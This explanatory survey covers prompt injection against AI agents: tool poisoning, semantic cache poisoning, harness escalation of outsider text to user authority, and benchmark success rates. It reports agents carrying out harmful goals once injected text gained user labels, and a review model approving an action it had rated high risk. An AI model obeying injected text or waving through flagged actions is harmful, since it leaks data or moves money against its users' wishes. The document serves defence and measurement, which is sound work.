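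Newer models differ widely in how vulnerable they are. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 was vulnerable in 8 of 530 test conditions (1.5%) and Amazon's Nova Pro in 245 of 493 (49.7%). None of the agent frameworks added a defence of its own, so vulnerability depended mostly on the choice of model. The paper warns that models may become more susceptible as they get better at following instructions, though Opus 4.8's low rate suggests that this isn't inevitable.

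This route requires the writer to run or take over a tool server that somebody has connected to the agent. As with skills, that connection makes the writer a supplier. The rug pull matters most for lasting influence, because the approval stays in force when the server changes the description. An operator can keep a copy of each approved description and disconnect the tool if the server sends a different one. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) lists other published defences that work later, by verifying an action before it takes effect, inspecting the calls and replies, or reversing an abnormal action.

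### Answers shared between users

Some services save money by reusing answers. Their software converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares that list with the lists for earlier questions. If an earlier question is similar enough, the user gets its stored answer and the model doesn't run. This system is called a semantic cache, and the large cloud providers offer it as a feature.

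*When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) showed that one user of such a service can cause another to receive a false answer. The attacker gets the answer stored in an entry that the software wrongly matches to other people's questions. The researchers attacked applications they ran themselves on three clouds, so no real customers were affected, and succeeded on average in 82% of attempts on AWS, 89% on Azure and 87% on Alibaba. In tests on GPTCache, an open-source cache, 70% to 96% of rephrased questions also returned the planted answer, depending on how much the attacker knew about the matching software.

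The attacker here is a user of the service, and counts as an outsider only in the loose sense that anyone can open an account. The model never receives the victim's question, so it isn't influenced at that point, and training it in authority levels can't help.

How long the effect lasts depends on the cache. Alibaba's default setting removes entries after ten seconds, so keeping one in the cache would take a request about every ten seconds, or roughly 8,600 a day. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest, which also limits how long a planted answer lasts on a busy service.

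Wu and colleagues tried three existing types of filter that judge each incoming question alone. The filters scored between 0.37 and 0.53 on average, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. A new check, which measures how unlikely the stored answer would be as a reply to the question, scored between 0.80 and 0.92. It works best on factual questions, since a planted product recommendation can look like a natural reply. Giving each user a separate cache would stop planted answers from reaching other users, but a single user rarely repeats a question, so most of the savings would be lost. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised to add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure were still investigating when the paper appeared.

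### How a harness can raise the authority of text

Tool results normally have no authority, and current models are fairly good at treating them that way. He and colleagues found that the harness can undo this. When a harness hands a task to a second agent, stores a goal or schedules a job, it builds a new context. Text that first arrived as a tool result may reappear there as a message from the user. He and colleagues write P(c) for the level at which a piece of content c first entered, and P_har(c) for the level the harness gives it later. Its authority has escalated whenever

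P_har(c) > P(c)

The model receives text with a genuine user label and treats it as it has learned to treat the user's words, so it needn't make any mistake about roles.

The attacker in these tests knew how the harness worked and controlled files in a project that the agent had opened. The researchers tried 13 harmful goals on six coding harnesses. While the text stayed at the tool level, three known injection techniques achieved none of the goals on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi, and at most 7 on Gemini CLI, the most exposed harness. After a harness raised the text to the user level, the attacker achieved all 13 goals on all six harnesses, with up to ten attempts at each. The success rate per attempt ranged from 32% to 100%.

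Three of the harnesses can have a second model review risky actions before they run, but this review didn't prevent the attacks. In one case, the reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk and approved it anyway because the history appeared to show that the user had asked for it.

Li and colleagues examined 12 harnesses and found 282 sources of loaded text that were open to some form of escalation. They describe each source by its content, role and scope, which is whether the text applies to one session, one project or everything the user does. Authority and duration can therefore rise separately, so a note that lasts for months may still count as data, while a delegated task may carry the user's authority for two minutes. Li and colleagues reported the problems to all the vendors and maintainers, and the developers of Codex and Gemini CLI have released versions meant to reduce them.

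### Keeping provenance intact

A role label shows where the harness has put a piece of text, whereas provenance records where the text came from and who could have written it. The two can differ even if no one lies. Suppose the office assistant from the earlier example reads a supplier's email with new bank details and asks a second agent to "update the supplier's record". The second agent sees a request from its user and cannot tell that the request depends on an email from someone outside the firm.

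Checking whether the text is true doesn't solve this. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a claim can stay correct while gaining authority its source never had. Even if the supplier's new bank details are genuine, an email isn't permission to change the record.

The harness therefore needs a record for each piece of text that includes:

- who could have written it
- the level at which it entered
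- the earlier texts it draws on
- the task and period for which it may be used
- whether a person approved it, and what exactly they approved

The harness should keep this record outside the text, because a model that writes a summary may leave out the source, and an outsider can write a false source into the text. The harness also has to attach the record before a memory system condenses a session, since condensing may merge the outsider's sentence and the user's into one entry.

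A cautious rule for new text comes from conventional information-flow security: it gets the lowest level of anything that went into it.

L(new) = min{ L(c₁), L(c₂), …, L(cₖ) }

Only a person who holds a higher level of authority can raise a text's level, for example when the user confirms a particular payment. It is hard to establish which texts influenced a model's output, because every token in the context can affect the next one. It is safest to assume that all of them did, but then anything an agent writes after opening a single web page counts only as data, which makes delegation almost useless.

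A harness can recover some of that usefulness by passing on both the user's original request, word for word and still labelled as the user's, and the first agent's version, labelled as data. The second agent can use the first agent's version to work out how to do the job, but takes its permission from the user's request. In the bank example, the user asked only for a summary of the morning's mail, so the second agent would find no request to change anything. The harness could also delegate before the first agent reads any outside text.

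*Conflux* (2026) applies a similar idea to permissions. An action may go ahead only if every party on record as having influenced it has the right to perform it:

allowed actions = Perm(p₁) ∩ Perm(p₂) ∩ … ∩ Perm(pₙ)

An action is allowed only if everyone who influenced it has permission to take it. An employee may change bank details and a stranger may not, so a change that both have influenced is not allowed. The paper proves that this rule confines an attacker, provided the provenance record is accurate. If the harness drops the stranger from the record, only the employee's permissions count and the change is allowed. The paper's tests on the AgentDojo benchmark covered only actions that read data.

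In longer chains of agents, the record must survive every handover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals agree on four things: preserving the whole chain, narrowing permissions at each step, tying authority to one task, and keeping evidence for an audit. The paper calls this a shared intuition among a few sources, well short of a consensus. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and requires a cryptographic link between the authority at each step and a grant from a human. This would expose a forged or altered grant, but it wouldn't show that the human wanted a particular action, since injected text can misdirect an agent whose authority is genuine.

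In Wang's experiments with a chain of four agents, the share of runs with contaminated output rose from 40% at the first agent to 75% at the last. Validation at every handover reduced the last figure to zero in 100 runs, but it had access to clean reference answers. He et al. attribute the harness problem to lost provenance but don't test a repair, so it is unclear how much these measures would help there.

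An operator can test whether a harness preserves provenance without staging an attack. The operator can put a harmless, recognisable sentence into a low-level source such as a test email, use each feature that delegates, stores or schedules work, and log the exact input that the model receives. If the sentence appears in that input under a user or system label, the harness has raised the sentence's authority. The log should also show what the permission reviewer receives, because a reviewer that sees only labels will treat the sentence as having more authority than its source.

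### Compared with control of the system prompt

The table sets these routes beside real control of the system prompt. The success rates come from different tests and don't rank the routes.

| Route | Duration | Breadth | Reliability | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Until the operator changes it | Every session of the application | Present every time; the model may still refuse | In the operator's own files |
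| Memory | Until someone deletes the entry and its copies | Sessions that share the memory | Needs storage, retrieval and compliance | In the memory list, if the product has one |
| Skill | Until the user removes it | Everyone who installs it | 12% to 53% without a defence | In files the user can read first |
| Tool description | As long as the tool is connected | Every agent that uses the tool | 1.5% and 49.7% for two models | In a log of what the server sends |
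| Shared cache | Seconds, or until newer entries displace it | Anyone who asks a similar question | 82% to 89% on three clouds | In the operator's cache; the user sees only an answer |
| Harness escalation | One task, or as long as a stored task remains | The agents that receive the task | 32% to 100% per attempt | In a log of the model's full input |

A popular skill comes closest to the system prompt in how long it lasts and how widely it applies. Its writer is also the least of an outsider, because each new victim has to install the skill or use an agent that installs things without asking. A stranger can plant an entry in an agent's memory without any such decision by the victim, and an email can be enough. But the stranger can't choose which later tasks will retrieve the entry, and usually reaches only one person's sessions.

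Harness escalation comes closest in authority, but it doesn't guarantee obedience, just as an operator who writes a system prompt can't be certain that the model will comply. When He and colleagues got openly harmful instructions into the system prompt of a secondary agent, Claude Code carried out none of the 13 goals, while OpenCode with a DeepSeek model carried out all of them. Claude Code's resistance failed when the instructions didn't reveal the harm.

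## Judging a claim that a route works

An attack success rate may mean that a stranger's email caused a working assistant to send out a private file, or only that a model repeated a code word a researcher had put in its context. A reader can tell these apart by splitting the claim into five links and checking the researchers' evidence for each.

| Link | What has to be true | Good evidence | Common shortcut |
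|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | An outsider could write the text there | A successful write from an account with no special rights | Researchers edit the test data themselves |
| Delivery | The system put the text into the context | A log of the model's full input | Researchers insert the text by hand |
| Influence | The model behaved differently because of the text | Runs that differ only in the text | Researchers blame the text for every bad output |
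| Action | The harness did something as a result | A record of the tool call and its details | Researchers count a phrase in the reply, or the tool's name |
| Harm | The action damaged someone or broke a rule | The state of the files or accounts afterwards | Researchers count calls to a simulated tool |

The chance that the whole chain holds is a product, in which the bar means "given":

P(harm) = P(placed) × P(delivered | placed) × P(influenced | delivered) × P(acted | influenced) × P(harmed | acted)

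Researchers who insert the text by hand set the probabilities of placement and delivery to one. This is a reasonable way to study a model, and an operator can estimate the actual probabilities from the system's logs. But multiplying the probabilities together only makes sense if they all come from the same kind of text and the same kind of system.

### Evidence for each link

Judging placement means checking who owns each piece of text. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests, lets attackers change only outside text that they control. The user's words, the agent's own output and fields that the platform fills in are off limits. Its definition of an injection also depends on what the text's owner is entitled to decide. A company may set the amount on its own invoice, so a changed amount there doesn't count as an injection,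 but it does count if an unrelated email changes the amount. This keeps the definition of an attack clear, though an operator who pays an inflated invoice loses the money whether or not it counts as an attack.

A test can easily fail to deliver the attacker's text to the agent, though this is easy to check. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark for agents that read email, files and databases. The benchmark's software inserted the attacker's text only when one field of the test case matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. The text never reached the agent in 39 of 43 attack cases, but the benchmark counted all 43 as attempts. Shaw's replacement software won't start if the intended location doesn't exist or if the user's task would never lead the agent to read it.

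Planted text can reach a model without affecting it. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that withholds suspicious search results from a model. A follow-up test used 104 planted pages that the study's search system already ranked in its top five, so all 104 reached the context when the filter was off. Two small models answered questions with those pages in context, and the researchers could not confirm that either model had followed a planted instruction in any case. The filter removed the planted instruction from 83 of the 104 contexts. This reduced exposure, but the test could not show a reduction in successful attacks because none had been confirmed without the filter. The Alibaba Cloud incident, discussed later, also involved delivery without a demonstrated effect.

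An outsider can also influence a model's words much more easily than its actions. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, ran 14,560 tests on an open-source agent harness. Three of their 35 attack goals only required the model to output a chosen string, while the other 32 required a sensitive action such as sending mail or money. A second model judged the attack fully successful in 35.7% of the runs with output goals and 2.5% of the runs with action goals, a difference that the overall rate of 5.3% doesn't show. By a separate rule-based count, the planted text reached the model in another 21.6% of runs but produced neither an explicit refusal nor what the attacker wanted.

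Scoring an attack only by the name of the tool the agent used can greatly overstate its success. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was targeting, even if the user's own task needed that tool. Shaw rescored the same 258 recorded runs and found a success rate of 21.7% by tool name but 1.2% by the details of each call. One small model had a reported rate of 62.8%. In the corrected test it followed none of 43 attacks, although it had opened the planted text in 41 of them. Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe, because nobody had adapted the attacks to it.

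Few studies directly test the last step, from an attempted action to a real effect. The tools in the DeepSeek Harness tests recorded each call without carrying it out, so the results count only attempts. In a real product, the user might have to confirm a payment, or the mail server might reject a message. Simulated tools are still the right choice for most research, as long as researchers claim only that the model attempted the action.

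### The controls

The basic control is a clean run, which is the same task without the planted text. Adding any text can disturb a model, so researchers also need a run with harmless text of similar length. The kind of filler matters. In one experiment in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026), a small model scored 59.1% on a general-knowledge test with no filler, 57.5% with ordinary neutral filler, and 36.0% with the same length of blank space. A study that used blank space as its control could therefore make an attack look harmless by comparison. The filler's topic probably matters as well. *MUDDLE* (2026) found that documents on a related subject lowered GPT-5 mini's accuracy more than unrelated documents of equal length, though the effect was small and varied between models. The best control is therefore ordinary prose on the same subject, with the false or hostile part taken out.

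*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) has a good example of the procedure, though it studied an unrelated question, how a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The researchers replaced the earlier answers with a neutral phrase, repeated until it matched the original length. They chose 300 cases before seeing any results for the length-matched text, and 264 gave usable comparisons. They measured length in words separated by spaces, which don't correspond exactly to tokens.

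Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed. They should cover several tasks, with several attempts at each, because three attempts at one task mostly show how the model handles that task. Researchers also have to fix the model version and record the dates and settings, or they may mistake an update halfway through for an effect of the text.

Researchers should write down their test for success before anyone sees the results. Zhou and colleagues chose theirs after looking at preliminary labels, so they disclose this and treat that part of their study as exploratory. The choice of test can noticeably change the headline success rate. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, the rate was 19.6% with a judging model and 15.4% with a set of fixed rules.

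Any judge also makes errors, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what these do to the result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. On average, the measured rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each. The problem is worse when attacks rarely work. If the true rate is 1%, and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured rate is nearly 6%, and most of the attacks counted as successes actually failed.

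An attack success rate near zero also needs a control, because an agent may fail to leak an email only because it can't send one. One of the models Shaw screened failed all ten trivial tool-use tasks, so Shaw reported its security as unmeasurable.

### Access that a study grants without saying so

Researchers often give their imagined attacker advantages that an outsider would not have. Sometimes they mention these only when describing the set-up, and the reader has to work out how they affect the result.

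Tests usually guarantee that the planted text reaches the model. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan collected 85 recorded agent sessions and chose places for planted text that outsiders could reasonably reach. It then replayed each session on the tested model from the point where the text appeared. This method accounts for where an outsider could plant text, but it assumes delivery, since the tested model might never have opened that page by itself. The ethics statement of *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) notes that an attacker who plants content can't control whether or when an agent reads it.

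Extra information is another form of access. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. That is a demanding test, but the competitors could see the agent's full conversation, unlike someone who emails a stranger's assistant. The success rates, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model, are therefore those of a well-informed attacker. The researchers themselves call their threat model permissive.

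Changes to the outer instructions are the most serious case. If researchers rewrite the system prompt so that the model cooperates with text in documents, they have used deployment-level access, and the result no longer shows what an outsider can do. The same applies if they run the attack from the owner's account, as GitInject found with the error logs.

A short statement of what the attacker can access or change prevents most of this confusion. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives a good example, in which the attacker can influence retrieved content and tool outputs but can't edit the system prompt, the defence or the scoring code. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists this information among the minimum details needed to repeat a test.

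### "Poisoned into Action"

Wu, Chang and Yan (2026), in *Poisoned into Action*, followed planted text from a document collection to a saved result. They tested Jev, a hosted model that chooses one action from a fixed list. It decided whether to release a document in 10 of the 20 tasks and how urgently to treat a security incident in the other 10. Each task contained a code that the model had to look up in reference documents, and the planted text misstated what such codes meant.

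The design covers most of the controls. The researchers ran each task three times per condition, 60 runs in all, on one named version of the model. They included clean runs and runs with neutral text padded to a similar length, and they fixed their three main comparisons in advance. A simple program carried out the chosen action in a sandbox without access to the correct answers. A separate program then checked the saved state to distinguish actions that were only wrong from those that broke a security rule.

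| What the attacker could change | Wrong actions in 60 runs | Broke the security rule |
|---|---|---|
| The outer instructions | 60 | 30 |
| A low-trust note in the task's data | 10 | 0 |
| A document that the researchers put straight into the context | 0 | 0 |
| A document in the collection, found by ordinary retrieval | 5 | 5 |
| The same document with a companion, found by ordinary retrieval | 1 | 1 |

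In the top three rows, an attacker who controlled the outer instructions succeeded every time, and one who could only supply a document never did. Pooling those rows would give a success rate of 39%, which doesn't describe any of these attackers, so Wu, Chang and Yan warn against combining the rates. The rows also differ in wrapping and number of documents, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of authority alone. Documents that arrived by ordinary retrieval, which used different text, did cause errors, so guaranteed delivery isn't necessarily the worst case.

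Another part of the study shows why a comparison with neutral text is useful. The researchers fixed the false text's position in the context and either kept or removed the correct reference. With the reference removed, the model chose wrongly in 119 of 120 runs with the false text, but also in 60 of 120 with neutral text in its place, because it lacked the information it needed. With the reference present, it chose wrongly in 55 runs with the false text and in none with neutral text. An outsider who can only add documents can't remove the correct reference, so the 119 figure also depends on access that such a person wouldn't have.

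None of the three comparisons planned in advance reached statistical significance, and the retrieval result wasn't one of the three. The five violations came from three of the ten incident tasks. The tasks and planted documents had also been used in earlier development, so they weren't a fresh test. The study supports the claim that, in these simulated workflows, adding one document to a collection could lead through ordinary retrieval to an action that broke a security rule, while 60 clean runs produced no such action. The researchers added the document themselves, so whether an outsider could do so depends on the particular system.

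### "Hidden in the Comments"

*Hidden in the Comments* reports much larger numbers for a shorter chain of steps. The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. When a comment in the code asked for something insecure, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions contained a weakness of at least medium severity. On ordinary coding tasks, the range was 1.7% to 5.1%.

The two sets of tasks differ in more than the comment. Every attack task was a small piece of a web application in which a user's input reached a sensitive operation. The ordinary tasks were mostly general programming, with little opportunity for a security flaw. The ratio between the two conditions, 17 to 49 depending on the model, therefore reflects both the instruction and the difference in tasks, as the researchers acknowledge. They cite a 2022 study in which roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions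 in security-relevant scenarios contained weaknesses with no attacker involved. That study used a different model and scoring method, but it suggests that a fair baseline could be far above 5%.

A better comparison would keep the surrounding code and change only the comment. The researchers explain that this would also need a better detector, because theirs might flag the surrounding code whatever the comment said. It combined five tools and counted any sufficiently serious weakness, whether or not the comment had asked for it. Without the tool that matched known patterns, the attack rates fell to about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two, still far higher than on the ordinary tasks.

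The prompt also has an access problem. Its outer template included an instruction to complete the parts of the code marked by comments, and one of those comments contained the insecure request, so the model had already been told to do what the comment described. A developer may well make such a request in practice, but the test can't show that a model would act on a stranger's comment when the user had asked for something else.

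At most, the study shows that these ten models usually produced code with a detectable weakness when told to complete marked comments in web code that asked for one. The researchers didn't test whether a developer would accept the code or whether anyone could exploit it. They also left out commercial assistants and the largest models, which have had more safety training. An operator who uses one of the tested models still has good reason to review its code.

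### Testing responsibly

Most of these tests don't need to touch anyone else's system. Shaw used stand-in tools with invented addresses and records, so a successful attack sent nothing out. Operators who test their own assistant should do the same in a separate account, because a successful test on a live account may leak real mail or leave planted text in a real user's saved memory.

Testing another company's product requires permission. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise for companies that want outsiders to test their AI systems. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. This complicates tests of indirect injection, because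 the test text may have to pass through a mail provider or website that has not given permission.

Some companies also pay for reports. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a programme that accepts cases where an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. Anyone testing connections to outside tools through MCP must follow the terms of the other companies involved. To qualify, an attack must work at least half of the time, which makes reports easier to reproduce. A flaw that works one time in five would not qualify, though it could still affect many people in a popular product.

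Researchers who find a flaw in a product should tell the provider privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. Their report should include the model version, the dates, the account's permissions, a log of what reached the model and the matching clean runs. *Hidden in the Comments* was published without notice to vendors, on the grounds that the behaviour was common to independently released open models and wasn't a flaw in one deployed product. Even then, the material can be released in stages. Shaw released the test software and the method first, and held back the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper was public.

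## Measuring how often a route works

An attack success rate depends on what researchers put in the denominator. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, entrants could try an attack and look at the result before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers divided successes by attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

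### One attempt or several

The simplest rate is the chance p that a single attempt succeeds. But an outsider can often try again, by sending another email or editing a web page, so some developers also publish the chance of at least one success within k attempts. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

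P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, this gives 14% within 15 attempts and 87% within 200.

Real results usually fall below this curve because some scenarios are much weaker than others. If a test has m scenarios, and scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the average over all of them is

P(k) = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

If every attack works in one of ten scenarios and none works in the other nine, the average success rate per attempt is 10%. From that average, the first formula predicts a 79% chance of success within 15 attempts. The true chance is 10% however many attempts the attacker makes, because the first attempt always succeeds in the weak scenario and every attempt fails in the others. The formula also overestimates the chance of success, though by less, whenever rates differ between scenarios, because each additional percentage point of p adds less to P(k) than the one before.

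Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published in July with its model Claude Opus 5, reports a test in which attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 simulated browser tasks. They succeeded in 3.70% of the attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, they would have broken about 40 tasks, but they broke only 11.

The technology news site VentureBeat reported an older case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If the attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the actual rate was 78.6%. That equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios.

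An outsider can also try the same attack on many people. If 1,000 assistants read the same email and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, the expected number of victims is five. This average holds even if the outcomes are correlated, as they may well be when all the assistants run on the same model. But with correlated outcomes, most such emails might fail everywhere while an occasional one succeeds against hundreds of people.

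### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic compares models on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The benchmark grew out of the competition, which had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools in 18 of them, for example in healthcare or finance, worked on a code project in 15, and operated a computer through the screen in 8. Each scenario specified the user's harmless task, where the outsider's text would appear, the harmful action and the test for success. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply had concealed it.

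The researchers built a benchmark from the entries by keeping only attacks that had worked. They took up to nine for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them against every model. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts in the competition had succeeded, compared with 2.5% of the selected attacks. The selected attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. A benchmark rate therefore applies to attackers who start with attacks that have already worked, while a competition rate also counts their failed drafts.

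One recorded success can be due to chance. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model they had first worked against. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the repeats succeeded.

The version in Anthropic's July card has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. By September, it had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. All of them aim at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments.

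The selection raises the rates, because attacks that work on several models are stronger than those most strangers would write. But the attacks are fixed, and the rates would be higher if someone adapted them to the model under test. Models that took part in a competition also do worse, because entrants wrote attacks specifically for them. For this reason, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's July result as not directly comparable, and in September it left out models that had been competition targets.

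Test conditions weren't the same for every company's models either. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, but tested rival models through public services that may have included such protections. If anything, this should put Claude at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, the developers that supported the competition received the attacks on their own models. Training on those attacks could make a later model perform better on similar attacks than on new ones.

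### Checking a published figure

In the July card, Anthropic reports an attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 of 0.5% for one attempt and 5.5% within 15. It describes these figures as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after k attempts, but doesn't explain how the benchmark calculates them. An attempt could be a repeat of the same attack or a new one from the set, so readers need the calculation before they can compare the figures with the formula.

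The benchmark has about 40 attacks per scenario. If only one of the 40 works, an attacker who tries 15 different attacks will find it 37.5% of the time. An attacker who picks 15 at random, possibly repeating some, will find it 31.6% of the time.

With independent attempts, Opus 4.8's rate within 15 would be

1 − 0.995^15 = 7.2%

Differences in success rate between scenarios can explain the gap between this prediction and 5.5%. For example, if three of the 28 scenarios had a success rate of 4.7% per attempt and the other 25 had zero, the average success rate would be 0.5% per attempt and 5.5% within 15 attempts. Other patterns would also fit, and the two published figures aren't enough to tell which is right. Rounding can't explain the gap, because any rate that rounds to 0.5% gives a prediction between 6.5% and 7.9%.

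The same calculation for other models gives the following results. The July and September figures come from different versions of the benchmark.

| Model and card | One attempt | Within 15, if independent | Within 15, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
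| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.07% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the formula predicts nearly twice the published figure. For Fable 5.1 it fits, because successes were so rare that an attacker would seldom have succeeded twice in the same scenario within 15 attempts. The 0.07% comes from the raw counts in Anthropic's September card, which reports five successes in 7,124 runs. Raw counts are worth looking for when rates are very low, since the card's headline figure of 0.1% would have predicted 1.5%.

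### What zero successes prove

Each attack in the GitInject tests ran five times per model, and many never worked. To see how much five failures prove, one can use the Wilson interval, a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. For an observed rate p̂ in n runs, its ends are

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When there are no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to

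z² / (n + z²)

For five runs, this is 3.84/8.84, or 43.4%. A rate that high is possible, since an attack that works 40% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing five times in a row.

| Failures in a row | Upper end of the 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | 43.4% |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

About 300 runs without a success are enough to show, with a one-sided 95% bound, that an attack's true success rate is below 1%. An attack with a rate of exactly 1% fails n times in a row with probability 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. The Wilson interval requires 381 such runs because it allows for error on both sides.

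The runs also have to cover enough different tasks. In the September browser tests, attackers made ten attempts at each of 110 tasks against Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards on, and none succeeded. The upper end of the interval is 0.35% if the results are treated as 1,100 separate attempts and 3.4% if they are treated as 110 tasks. An operator whose agent does a different kind of work should use the larger figure, because ten attempts at one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence about other tasks.

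Small differences between models can also be due to chance. On computer-use tasks, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. The intervals for these success rates, 0.02% to 0.26% and 0.08% to 0.42%, overlap widely, and Anthropic treats the difference as noise.

### Results by model

On the July version of the benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model with restricted access. The rate was 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had rates of 20.0% (Sol), 30.4% (Terra) and 43.9% (Luna). Sol's rate was only slightly lower than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

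In September, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate on the enlarged benchmark, at 1.0%, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had 9.2%, and most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53%. Opus 5's rate was 4.8%, more than double its July figure. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks and changed which filters were on, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model had become weaker. Because the test changed, figures from different cards can't be plotted as a trend.

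Nearly all of Fable 5.1's remaining weakness was in computer use, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1%. The rate was 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. In the original competition, tool use had been the weakest area, with an average success rate of 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. An operator therefore can't assume that the riskiest kind of task stays the same from one generation of models to the next.

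OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Indirect injections, which arrive in text from outsiders, therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, 287 times the rate for direct ones. This figure can't be compared with the 3.1% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on Gray Swan's benchmark unless both evaluations used the same attacks and the same test for success.

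The security company PromptArmor claims that its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon. *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and builds its attacks from methods seen in real incidents. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to find them. Still, even one verified success means that the zero success rates on other benchmarks depend on the attacks they use as well as on the model.

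Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the new system card, lists a section on prompt injection in agents. That section is the place to start for operators who use Fable 5.2, since Fable 5.1's rates may not apply to the new model.

### Results by surface

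Anthropic also tests its models with attackers that improve through practice. For coding and computer use, it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones, with 200 attempts per scenario. The browser tests use attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts per task.

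The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, as reported in the September card, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched on. In each cell, the figure before the slash is the success rate without injection safeguards, and the figure after it is the rate with them. For coding and computer use, the safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool results and flag likely injections before the model acts. For browser use, it is "auto mode", which adds a filter that can block dangerous actions.

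| Surface | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 9.26% / 2.05% | 9.70% / 2.42% | 2.68% / 0.39% | 0.3% / 0.09% |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 56.87% / 12.80% | 86.87% / 34.09% | 90.93% / 18.21% | 19.47% / 15.76% |
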